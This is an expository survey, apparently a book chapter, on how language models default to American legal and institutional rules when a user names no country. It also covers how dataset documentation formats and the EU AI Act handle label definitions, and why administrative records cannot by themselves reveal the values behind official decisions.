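People who ask a chatbot about tax or parental leave often don't mention where they live. During the 2026 tax season, Canadian accountants were correcting AI-generated guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadians, according to a trade magazine cited in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026). A model's jurisdictional default is the country or region whose rules it applies when the user doesn't name one.

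### How official categories reach a language model

The statutes, forms, statistics and guidance that a language model learns from in pretraining often don't name the country they apply to. An American state's web page on unemployment benefits rarely needs to include "in the United States", because its readers know where they are. As with pooled records, the country that supplies most of the text on a subject will have the most influence on the model's answers.

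In English, language models probably assume the rules of the United States. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an estimate that American servers hosted 51.3 percent of the content in C4, a filtered collection of web pages, while servers in India, which came next, hosted 3.4 percent. These figures are only a rough guide to where the text came from, since a British charity can rent an American server.

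Later tuning can reinforce the default. Suppose a tax question names no country, and a rater in Ohio prefers an answer that mentions the Internal Revenue Service because it seems more specific. That rating rewards the model for assuming American law.

In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) studied a simpler convention, the choice between American and British English, in both pretraining and post-training. They compiled 1,813 pairs of variant words and spellings and counted them in the training data. American forms were more common in all six pretraining collections and all 21 public post-training datasets they examined. These forms made up 76 percent of the matches in the post-training data, and 81 percent in the part used for preferences, reward models and safety. When ten models answered questions in English, 66 to 79 percent of each model's answers leaned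 American.

This suggests that a default follows the training data, but Nayeem and Rafiei did not train models on different mixtures to see whether the default changed. They also measured vocabulary, which is easier to count than law. A model's default doesn't always match its developer's country. In their tests, StableLM-2, from a British company, leaned American in about 74 percent of its answers. Its tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces, divided every word on their list exactly as GPT-4's did.

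### Forty-four questions without a country

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested which country's facts and rules language models assume when a question names no country. Their test, LocQA, has 44 questions, such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "When does the fiscal year start?" Annotators translated them into 12 languages and answered them for 49 locales, each a country paired with a language spoken there, which gives 2,156 questions with answers. The language of each question is the only clue to the country. The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

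They measured US bias in each language other than English as

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

P_obs is the share of questions for which the model's response included the American answer. P_exp is how often that answer would be correct, averaged over the questions and the language's locales. Subtracting P_exp accounts for rules that countries share. For example, in LocQA the drinking age is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may simply be right.

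Averaged over the models and the 11 languages, American answers made up 26 percent of the data but appeared in 50 percent of responses, a bias of 0.24. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. The responses included American answers in several ways:

| What the response did | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added the American answer to a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" telephone code, a model listed Korea's, America's and Japan's |
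| Chose the answer that matched the American one when several were valid | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gave 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
| Replaced the local answer with the American one | 6.5% | Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gave the date of the American one |

Complete replacement therefore happened in about one response in fifteen, much less often than readers might infer from the headline figure. The measure also penalises long lists. If the American answer is correct in two of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, a response that lists every valid answer without favouring any scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 on that question, because it includes the American one.

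Bias was lowest, at 0.05, on the questions in Mor-Lan and colleagues' "Law" group, but this is weak evidence that models handle law well. The group has only three questions, and two of them, on jaywalking and pepper spray, are yes-or-no questions. The American answer was correct 54 percent of the time, which left less room for bias. Other legal questions, on the drinking age, parental leave and driving licences, are in the "State and Country" group, where bias was 0.30.

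Models also favoured some countries over others that share their language. In Spanish, the answers over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Population explained about 41 percent of the variation between locales, on a logarithmic scale. The amount of text each country contributes might explain more, but LocQA doesn't measure it.

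### What tuning adds

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They put three solved examples before each question to help the untuned models answer in the right format. The examples all used facts that are the same everywhere, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Tuned models were more biased towards the US in every model family, but they showed less preference for particular countries among those that share a language.

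Their explanation is that tuning models to be helpful leads them to list more answers. This makes any one local answer less dominant, but the extra answer is often the American one. Tuned models did give more valid answers per question, and this increase correlated closely with the increase in US bias (r = 0.95). But the measure counts any response that includes the American answer, so some of the increase in bias would occur even if models chose the extra countries at random. Comparing how often base and tuned models replace the local answer would better test whether tuning makes them more American.

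Other evidence also points to the later stages of training. Nayeem and Rafiei found that models predicted American forms more readily than British ones, and that this gap was wider after post-training in all five model families they compared. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested something closer to a value judgement. They gave the base and post-trained versions of seven small open models stories about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were nearly neutral. After post-training, the three models from Western companies moved against China, and three of the four from Chinese companies moved towards it. Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, went from roughly even odds to favouring China by about 18 to 1.

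Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight. Bladon and Bent concede that base models may have preferences that their multiple-choice questions did not reveal. Their title overstates what the experiment shows, because post-training also uses data. Comparing a model before and after post-training cannot show whether the change came from human ratings, example answers or company policy.

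### The language of the question

A model could favour one country whatever language the user writes in, or it could switch countries with the language. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) draws this distinction with a model trained mainly in Korean, which might respond to a question in Chinese with the answer for Korea or the one for China. LocQA mainly measures how often models give American answers to questions in other languages, while Wang and Suresh looked for switching.

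The researchers wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that named a country. They gave the prompts in English and Mandarin Chinese to four American and three Chinese models, under three sets of instructions, which produced 2,520 responses. One bilingual annotator coded each response by the country whose framework it mainly used, without knowing which model had written it. A second coder checked 150 of them and agreed on 83 percent.

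The table pools all seven models and compares their responses with no added instruction and with an instruction to give a single best answer.

| Framework used | English, no instruction | English, single answer | Chinese, no instruction | Chinese, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 74.5% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 0.7% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Another country | 1.2% | 15.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
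| Several countries | 46.2% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| General principles only | 25.5% | 8.3% | 35.5% | 42.9% |

In English, instructing the models to give a single answer tripled the share of responses that used an American framework. In Chinese, about half used China's framework with or without that instruction. The American default in English was largely hidden until the models had to give one answer. A developer who tells a chatbot to be brief and direct could trigger that default by accident.

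The direction was the same in all seven models, wherever their developers were based, but the audit does not isolate a causal effect of language. Translation changes the wording as well as the language, and companies may add hidden instructions for users in some places. Wang and Suresh also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of human feedback. The Chinese prompts themselves point to mainland China, because they are in simplified characters, which are standard there but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and at least one uses the mainland's legal term for administrative review. The prompts are bare phrases, and a real user's question might reveal more about where they live.

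Wang and Suresh found that responses to Chinese prompts almost never used an American framework, whereas American answers appeared in half of LocQA's non-English responses. Much of this difference probably comes from the counting rules. LocQA counts any response that includes the American answer, but Wang and Suresh would code a response that compares China with the United States under "several countries".

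A default can also be a reasonable guess. Most people who write in simplified Chinese live in mainland China, so its rules will often apply. But they would be wrong for a Chinese-speaking worker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance, and that worker may be less able than a German to notice the mistake.

### Real questions and newer models

In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) checked for US bias in answers to 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots in English. An answer failed if the question gave no sign of a country but the answer presented American agencies, laws or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. For example, someone asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the answer listed the Internal Revenue Service and other American agencies.

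Without web search, the failure rate was 3 to 5 percent for GPT-5.4, about 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 13 to 14 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, depending on the type of question. Many of the questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, so the rate must be higher among questions whose answers depend on the country. The figures are also uncertain because US bias is hard to judge. Another language model did the scoring, and two of the researchers agreed only modestly on this criterion even after discussing their differences (0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

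More recent models still make mistakes on local rules. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected multiple-choice exam questions from 86 countries. One group of questions has answers that vary by country, such as speed limits and voting ages. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 76 to 78 percent of these correctly in the original language. When the researchers translated the questions into English, accuracy fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, compared with 1 to 6 points on questions whose answers are the same everywhere.

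The larger fall would make sense if the models had been using the language to work out the country. But accuracy also fell by 6 to 12 points on questions about local customs and historical figures, which have only one right answer. The original language may therefore also help a model recall local facts, and the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

### From legal defaults to moral views

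LocQA and Wang and Suresh's audit test facts and legal frameworks. Neither traces a default to particular training documents or shows that a model holds American or Chinese moral views. Mor-Lan and colleagues state that cultural values and moral norms are a separate question. These may not follow the same pattern. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models' answers to the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, with those of people in three countries. No model's answers were closest to those of people in its home country.

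Still, the law a model assumes by default can affect its answer when a question is both legal and moral. For example, a parent might ask whether leaving a seven-year-old alone for two hours is neglect. A model that applied Texas's narrow definition might reassure the parent, while one that applied a broader definition might not. Either answer could sound like a view about good parenting, even though it came from one state's rule for confirming reports. None of these studies tested such a question.

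### Naming the place and asking for it

The simplest remedy is for the user or developer to name the country. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested this by adding a line such as "Locale: Mexico" to each question. Models still made mistakes, and American answers made up a larger share of the more accurate models' mistakes. More accurate models can still give fewer American answers overall, because they make fewer mistakes. For example, if a model is wrong 40 percent of the time and a tenth of its errors are American answers, it gives the American answer in 4 percent of cases. A model that is wrong 10 percent of the time gives it in only 3 percent of cases, even if three tenths of its errors are American answers.

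Models have more difficulty when a question names several places. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave models the facts of a case and asked for the outcome under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. The contract may depend on a guardian's ratification in China and a legal representative's approval in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it. Models often picked the correct set of three outcomes but then failed to match each outcome to its legal system, so a model that has learned several countries' rules can still apply the wrong one.

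A general instruction about style also has limited effect. On encyclopedic questions in Nayeem and Rafiei's experiment, asking for British English reduced the share of answers that leaned American from 79 to 45 percent for GPT-4o, but only from 74 to 70 percent for StableLM-2.

In Ceron and colleagues' test, the overall rate of US bias rose from 9 to 13 percent when web search was turned on, even though search can find local sources. The rate fell significantly only for Gemini and roughly doubled for Claude. A search engine without the user's location may return American pages too.

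Instead of assuming a country, the model could ask where the user lives. In an example from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a tenant's landlord will not repair the heating. The recommended response explains the usual steps for requesting a repair, but before stating any deadline, it asks where the tenant lives and when they notified the landlord. Refusing to give legal advice also falls short because it doesn't help the tenant.

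Wang and Suresh also recommend asking which country the user means, or stating at the start which country the answer covers. They have not tested either remedy with users, and they warn that frequent questions could burden newcomers who don't know the local terms. If a system must answer before it knows the location, they suggest briefly comparing several countries. LocQA could count such a comparison as biased if it included the American rule, so developers need to decide whether to treat these comparisons as a fault or a safeguard.

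They also need to decide how precise a location to ask for. *Place Matters* (2025), a test of legal questions, names the city in each prompt because local ordinances govern matters such as planning and traffic. To answer the parent asking about neglect, the model would need the name of the state.

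## What dataset documentation can and cannot carry

A model can apply the right state's rule only if someone has recorded which state each case came from and which rule that state's officials followed. Since 2018, machine learning researchers have designed several standard formats for documenting datasets, though none specifically for administrative data.

### Four formats

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a list of questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, labeling, uses, distribution and maintenance, modeled on the sheets that give an electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. Some of the answers would reveal parts of a recording rule, such as what each row represents and whether the data was observed, reported or inferred. But the main question about labels can be answered truthfully with a description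 such as "child neglect, yes or no", which leaves out the rule for recording neglect.

Data statements document language datasets. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) describe the current version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. It has 17 elements, including the varieties of language in the texts and the backgrounds of the people who wrote and annotated them. For a collection of case notes, a data statement would show that American social workers wrote the notes in English, but not necessarily which state's law they were applying. McMillan-Major and Bender also advise dataset creators to state what they don't know, to start writing before they forget why they made their choices, and to publish the statement even if the data must stay confidential, as child welfare files do.

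CrowdWorkSheets is a set of questions about datasets labeled by paid online workers. It covers the exact instructions, how the developer chose the workers, and how their separate answers became one label. It also covers whether a changed definition could make the dataset less useful, since labels may rest on legal or medical definitions that change.

Software can read the fourth format, Croissant, directly. MLCommons, a consortium that develops standards for machine learning, published the current version in the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026). The required fields include the dataset's name, description, licence, creator and publication date, but none is specifically for explaining what a label means.

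Croissant's optional features could record much more. A publisher can link a column or a category to an outside definition, and attach a history to a dataset, a file, a column or a single value. In one of MLCommons' examples, each label comes with the age and gender of the person who assigned it. A child welfare agency could use the same feature to record which office made each decision and which version of the rule it followed.

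MLCommons' examples often link categories to entries in Wikidata, a public database of concepts. If two states linked their "neglect" columns to the same general entry, software could treat the columns as equivalent even if the states define neglect differently. To prevent this, each state would need to link to the legal definition it used when officials made the decision.

A dataset can also keep the same version number after a rule changes. For datasets that keep growing, MLCommons recommends a new version number when the structure changes, and says one "may be appropriate" after a major change in meaning. When Texas narrowed its definition of neglect, a table of its findings could have kept the same columns, so a publisher might have added the new cases under the old version number. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that people can make harmful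 decisions when they rely on outdated documentation.

### What a census archive keeps

The census archive IPUMS keeps the question wording, the instructions to census-takers, and notes on comparability along with its codes. It also records each variable's "universe", the people who were supposed to answer. Sobek and Cleveland explain that staff check the universe against the data because statistical offices sometimes change the universe during processing.

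Staff keep the comparability notes short because users could not cope with every detail. A note only alerts users to a problem and points them to the questionnaire or another source. Staff also give each block of questionnaire text an ID number, which lets the website show the exact questionnaire text for a variable.

For child welfare data, the nearest equivalents of the question and instructions are the state's legal definition and its manual for investigators. Which cases the data covers matters just as much. For example, Pennsylvania's part of the federal file excludes general protective cases.

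### Fields that would reveal a recording rule

A developer needs at least six pieces of information to know what a label means. Existing documentation formats have a place for most of them, but often only under a broader question.

| Field | A case where it matters | Nearest item in the four formats |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | Texas finds neglect only where a parent showed "blatant disregard" | Datasheet question about the label, or a Croissant link to a definition |
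| Threshold | New York raised its standard of proof | CrowdWorkSheets question about exact instructions |
| Unit of count | A robbery by ten people can count as one offence or ten | Datasheet question about what each row represents |
| Recording office | Michigan parole staff recorded some new crimes as parole violations | Datasheet question about who collected the data, or Croissant's history of a value |
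| Dates of rule changes | Sweden widened its definition of rape in July 2018 | CrowdWorkSheets question about changing definitions |
| Known differences from other sources | Vermont's child abuse hotline also takes calls about truancy | General questions about limitations |

Here is how an entry might look for the two invented offices used earlier, which grade reports from 1 to 5 for severity.

| Label: "neglect" | Office A | Office B |
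|---|---|---|
| Share of records | 80% | 20% |
| Legal definition | Failure to provide care that harms a child or creates a risk of harm | Failure to provide care that causes serious harm or an imminent risk of it |
| Threshold | Severity 3 or higher | Severity 4 or higher |
| Unit of count | One child on one report | One child on one report |
| Recorded by | Investigator, when the investigation ends | Investigator, when the investigation ends |
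| Universe | Reports accepted for investigation | Reports accepted for investigation |
| Rule changes | None from 2020 to 2025 | Threshold was 3 until June 30, 2022; this file has only later reports |
| Known differences | Labels severity-3 reports as neglect, unlike B | Hotline also takes truancy calls, which this file leaves out |
| Unknown | How often supervisors changed a grade | How often supervisors changed a grade |

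The entry is less than a page long, but someone who knows both offices has to write it. A developer with only the files could work out the shares and perhaps the thresholds, but not the legal definitions or the reason for B's missing years.

### How much people fill in

Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, checked 602 papers introducing mostly popular datasets for 30 items from Croissant and its extension for responsible AI. The average paper covered 19.2 of them. A language model extracted the answers, and people checked them for 102 of the papers. All 102 gave intended uses, 95 percent gave limitations and 93 percent described how the data was annotated. But only 26 percent gave the period in which the data was collected, and 13 percent explained how missing data was handled. Without the collection period or dates in the records themselves, a user can't tell whether the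 records come from before or after a rule change.

These figures may make documentation look worse than it is, because Arda and colleagues counted only what was in the paper. For example, 24 percent of the checked papers gave a licence, but some of the others may have had one on the dataset's web page. The figures can also make documentation look better than it is, because a paper can describe its annotation in detail without defining the category, and the audit would still count that item as covered.

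Even the documentation categories can be ambiguous. The people checking "publisher" agreed slightly less often than chance would predict, because some took it to mean the site hosting the data and others took it to mean the place of publication or the creators' institution.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025), first presented in 2023, audited the download pages of 100 popular datasets. Of these, 95 percent described earlier uses, but 39 percent described how the data was sampled, cleaned or labeled, and 19 percent gave the collection period. Only 2 percent mentioned uses to avoid.

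Rondina and colleagues noticed that when a repository's template included an item, that item was often present on almost every page there and absent elsewhere. For instance, information about updates appeared for every dataset from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, but for none from two other repositories. Adding a field for the legal definition might therefore get more people to supply one, although they could still fill it in badly.

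Model documentation has similar gaps. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined machine-readable inventories of models on Hugging Face and found major gaps in the information on training datasets and limitations.

Croissant has spread quickly, and 700,000 datasets now have Croissant metadata, according to MLCommons (2026). But platforms can generate the structural part automatically from a dataset's files, which contain column names and data types but not the law behind a label. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, now requires the responsible AI fields for dataset submissions, and Arda and colleagues have released a tool that drafts them from a paper. The tool can save time, but it can't recover a definition that the paper left out. Gebru and colleagues had argued against automating datasheets because they wanted creators to examine their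 assumptions as they answered the questions.

None of these audits tested whether developers who read the documentation trained their models differently. Gebru and colleagues tried out their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams were more likely to answer legal and ethical questions when these appeared alongside the relevant stage of work instead of in a separate section. This is evidence about how to get answers, but it doesn't show what developers do with them. The information may also be unavailable, since Balagopalan and colleagues report that developers of systems that judge people seldom disclose how they collected their labels.

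### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some of this work for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The Act applies to providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (see the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 10 of the Act sets rules for the data that providers use to train, validate and test these systems. Providers must have suitable practices for examining where the data came from and how it was labeled. They must also set out their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", which comes close to requiring them to explain how a label relates to its construct.

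Under Article 10, the data must also take into account the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A provider that trained a benefits tool on Swedish records and sold it in Denmark would have to consider whether differences between the two countries matter. The article doesn't specifically require a list of legal definitions or dates of rule changes, so whether the provider notices differences in these depends largely on how closely it looks.

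Article 10 also requires data to be, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. This could encourage a provider that mistakes a Danish rule for an error to change the Danish labels to match Swedish ones, believing that this improves the data.

Annex IV of the Act names datasheets as part of the technical documentation, along with the data's origin and the labeling procedures. Providers keep this documentation for the authorities and do not have to publish all of it.

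These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 8, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), and systems built into products have until August 2, 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could make it easier to check whether a label works differently for different groups.

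Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has separately required providers of new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content using an official template. The summary describes sources rather than individual labels. If it listed a state agency's website, readers would learn that the model was probably trained on that state's definition of neglect, but not whether the model applies that definition to families elsewhere.

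### From the document to the training run

Supervised training looks for the model f that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the input for case i, yᵢ is its label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and wᵢ is the weight given to the case, usually 1. The datasheet is not in the sum. If a developer saves the sample entry in the same folder as the two offices' files and changes nothing else, training produces the same model, and a severity-3 report still scores 0.8.

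To make a difference, the developer has to use what the entry contains. Some of the options have quite different effects on severity-3 reports:

| What the developer does | Result for severity-3 reports |
|---|---|
| Adds the office as an input | The model can learn A's rule for A and B's rule for B |
| Gives B's records four times the weight | The score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 |
| Leaves out A's severity-3 records | The score falls to 0, which is B's rule |
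| Tests B's severity-3 records separately | The score stays at 0.8, but the test finds 0% accuracy |

Changing the weights only produces a different mixture of the two rules. Leaving out A's severity-3 records would suit a tool meant only for office B, and would keep all the records on which the offices agree. The separate test doesn't change the model, but the developer could decide not to release it after seeing the results, whereas the high overall accuracy would give them little cause for concern.

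Some of the researchers and developers discussed earlier used documentation in these ways. Stark and colleagues turned Sweden's official code descriptions into inputs, the Allegheny team excluded most of the health variables whose definitions had changed, and the study of doctors' reports of physical abuse left out four states.

IPUMS uses the same metadata, including its correspondence tables, to produce both its data and its documentation. If staff find that a variable is clearly wrong, they can set a switch that removes it from the public system. When a user requests a smaller sample, the software adjusts the records' weights. But all of this happens before anyone trains a model.

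Croissant lets publishers attach machine-readable conditions to a dataset, such as "non-commercial use only". MLCommons expects software agents to check these conditions before using a dataset, so they can automatically exclude data they aren't permitted to use. But the conditions only cover permission, so an agent could confirm that two states allow researchers to use their child welfare files, and then pool the files even though the states define neglect differently.

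## What this means for specifying values

Specifying values means stating, through data, rewards or written principles, what a system should treat as better or worse. Administrative records are an attractive source because they hold millions of decisions that accountable officials made about real people, but they don't separate an agency's values from the other causes of those decisions. Each recorded decision also depends on what the agency believes about the case, how much staff and money it has, and what its recording rule counts. Many combinations of values and other causes would produce the same records, so even unlimited records can't show which combination did, which statisticians call an identification problem.

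### Four agencies with identical files

Suppose an agency's files show that it intervenes in a family only when the chance that the child is in danger exceeds 0.8. Let p be that chance, M the harm of missing a child in danger, and W the harm of a wrongful intervention. Intervening does less expected harm than leaving the family alone when

pM > (1 − p)W

or, rearranged, when p > W / (W + M). If a wrongful intervention is four times as bad as a missed case, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. An observer might run the calculation backwards and conclude from the threshold that the agency holds this view.

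But an agency that regards the two mistakes as equally bad could have the same threshold because it is short of staff. It would like to intervene whenever p is above 0.5. If 30 families a week are above 0.5 and its staff can handle only ten, it will take the ten with the highest p, which may be the ones above 0.8. Scarce staff time adds a penalty S to every intervention, so the condition becomes pM > (1 − p)W + S. With M and W both equal to 1, an S of 0.6 gives a threshold of 0.8.

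Mistaken beliefs and recording rules can have the same effect:

| Source of the threshold | How the agency weighs the two mistakes | Why its files show 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Wrongful intervention is four times as bad | It chooses to act only above 0.8 |
| Resources | Equally bad | Its staff run out at 0.8 |
| Beliefs | Equally bad | It underestimates danger, and takes a true chance of 0.8 for 0.5 |
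| Recording rule | Equally bad | It acts above 0.5, but records only the interventions that a court approved, all of them above 0.8 |

A model trained on any of these files would learn the same threshold. That might suit the agency that chose the threshold, but the understaffed agency might buy the model to relieve its shortage and get a tool that still applies the threshold the shortage imposed. Real files are even harder to interpret because officials often learn the outcome only for the families they investigated, so nobody knows the true chance of danger for the rest.

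### Why watching more behaviour does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

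Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. For example, the person may want nothing and act from fixed habit, or want exactly whatever they do. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation also gives one of similar length. A child welfare agency could then be described as wanting children to come to harm and consistently failing to achieve it.

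Nobody believes this about a child welfare agency. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people rule it out using "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from the behaviour itself. They compare this to David Hume's argument that what ought to be can't be derived from what is.

The result is limited because it depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and because the claim that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. A developer also needs to consider only the plausible explanations, but the four agencies in the table are all plausible and their files are identical.

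### Evidence from outside the files

Some outside evidence could distinguish the four agencies. If the understaffed agency hires more people, its threshold should fall, while the agency that chose 0.8 should keep that threshold. Hospital records could show whether an agency underestimates danger. An agency's manual would show what it counts as an intervention. Researchers could also ask staff what they would do in hypothetical cases where they know the probability of danger and staff time is unlimited.

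Each of these tests still needs an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The hiring test assumes that the agency keeps the same values when new staff arrive and uses those staff sensibly. These assumptions are modest, but a developer should state them because the conclusion about the agency's values depends on them.

Answers to direct questions also need checking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. It suggests repeating questions in a later session, rewording them, randomising their order, and asking several questions about the same concept. In its analysis of two datasets of human ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and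 moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

That is a large effect, though it doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, since consistent people may differ from inconsistent ones in other ways. Consistency is even weaker evidence of officials' values. A caseworker who faithfully applies the state's definition of neglect would pass all of these tests without necessarily agreeing with the definition. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable even if the developer meant something else.

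### Three forms of pluralism

If the evidence shows that places really do hold different standards, the developer has to decide what the model should do with them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three possibilities, which can be illustrated with the parent who asks whether leaving a seven-year-old alone for two hours is neglect.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers (the "Overton window" is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time). The model might explain that some states would treat this as neglect, others would not, and why they differ. A steerably pluralistic model adopts whatever perspective the user or developer specifies, so if the parent names Texas, it applies Texas's definition. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does. If 80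 percent of officials would call this neglect, the model calls it neglect 80 percent of the time.

Sorensen and colleagues describe limits to all three approaches. For an Overton-pluralistic model, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice can make a fringe view look respectable. Steering requires deciding which perspectives to allow, and broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. Matching a distribution requires a target population and reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It would also be a strange way to decide individual cases, because two identical families could get different decisions by chance.

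The appropriate form depends on what the model knows. Sorensen and colleagues reserve the word "reasonable" for answers that nobody can conclusively verify. If the parent hasn't named a state, several answers are reasonable. Once the parent names Texas, Texas law rules some of them out, and still giving every state's view would be unhelpful.

A developer also has to say whose judgements the model should reflect. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works and sort those that meet their criteria by form of pluralism and by reference group: a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Seven works studied steering towards a country or region and ten studied matching its distribution of answers, but none studied whether a model covers the range of views within a country or region. For official rules, choosing the right country isn't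 enough, because a survey of Texans would show what Texans think neglect is, which may differ from Texas law.

### What each option fixes and leaves open

The simplest option is to adopt one stated convention and apply it everywhere. This treats every case alike, and people can read the rule and object to it. The approach suits international statistics, or a company enforcing its own policy. But it doesn't settle whose convention to adopt, and it gives wrong answers wherever local law differs. Even where no law applies, a Kenyan job scheme might reasonably reject the international definition of unemployment.

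A developer can instead condition the model on jurisdiction, which is a form of steering. As in the two-office example, the developer still needs a rule for places with no data, and another for users who don't give their location. The model also has to follow the standard the developer specifies, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested this on 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial. They described each case by 45 yes-or-no features and used regression to estimate how much weight the court gave each one. They did the same for ten language models and compared each model's weights with the court's, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. Without guidance, the models' scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When they told the models how the court had weighed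 the features in the past, eight of the ten moved closer to the court. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from −0.06 to about 0.63.

The same method largely failed on consumer credit records from Germany, which Weller and Barkett treat as a bank's past decisions. Even after the models learned the bank's weights, none scored above 0.21. Before that guidance, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 percent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 percent, yet their accuracy was similar, at 52.5 and 48.3 percent. A lender could not have told from accuracy alone which standard it was getting. But random guessing would be right half the time, so the models may have been bad at the task. Two institutions are also too few to show when steering works.

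Keeping the distribution of answers preserves information that a single label discards. If a model reports that 80 percent of these records are labeled neglect and that the labels differ by office, a caseworker can see that the category is contested, but someone still has to decide what to do about the family.

Finally, a developer can write explicit principles and use them to explain reasons and specify when to use the other options, such as "Apply the law of the user's state. If you don't know the state, ask." Their success depends on whether readers interpret them the same way and whether training makes a model act on them.

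### How much a written definition settles

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) studies how much detail a definition needs. Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco, where a "constitution" is a long document defining one category of harmful content. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines, with required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on difficult cases.

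They first compared the constitutions with their own paragraph-length definition, labels from human annotators, and four published sets of definitions, including OpenAI's and Meta's. GPT-5.4 applied each definition to the same 392 test conversations. For non-violent crime, the labels from any two of these sources differed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000. The published definitions produced very different labels because a paragraph can't settle whether the category includes, say, copyright infringement or drug manufacture. For hate speech, the labels differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000.

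Berlin and Swanda attribute the low figure for hate speech to its clearer boundaries. Another likely reason is that the test set has no hate speech category. If few of the conversations contain hate speech, most will be classified as free of it even under quite different definitions.

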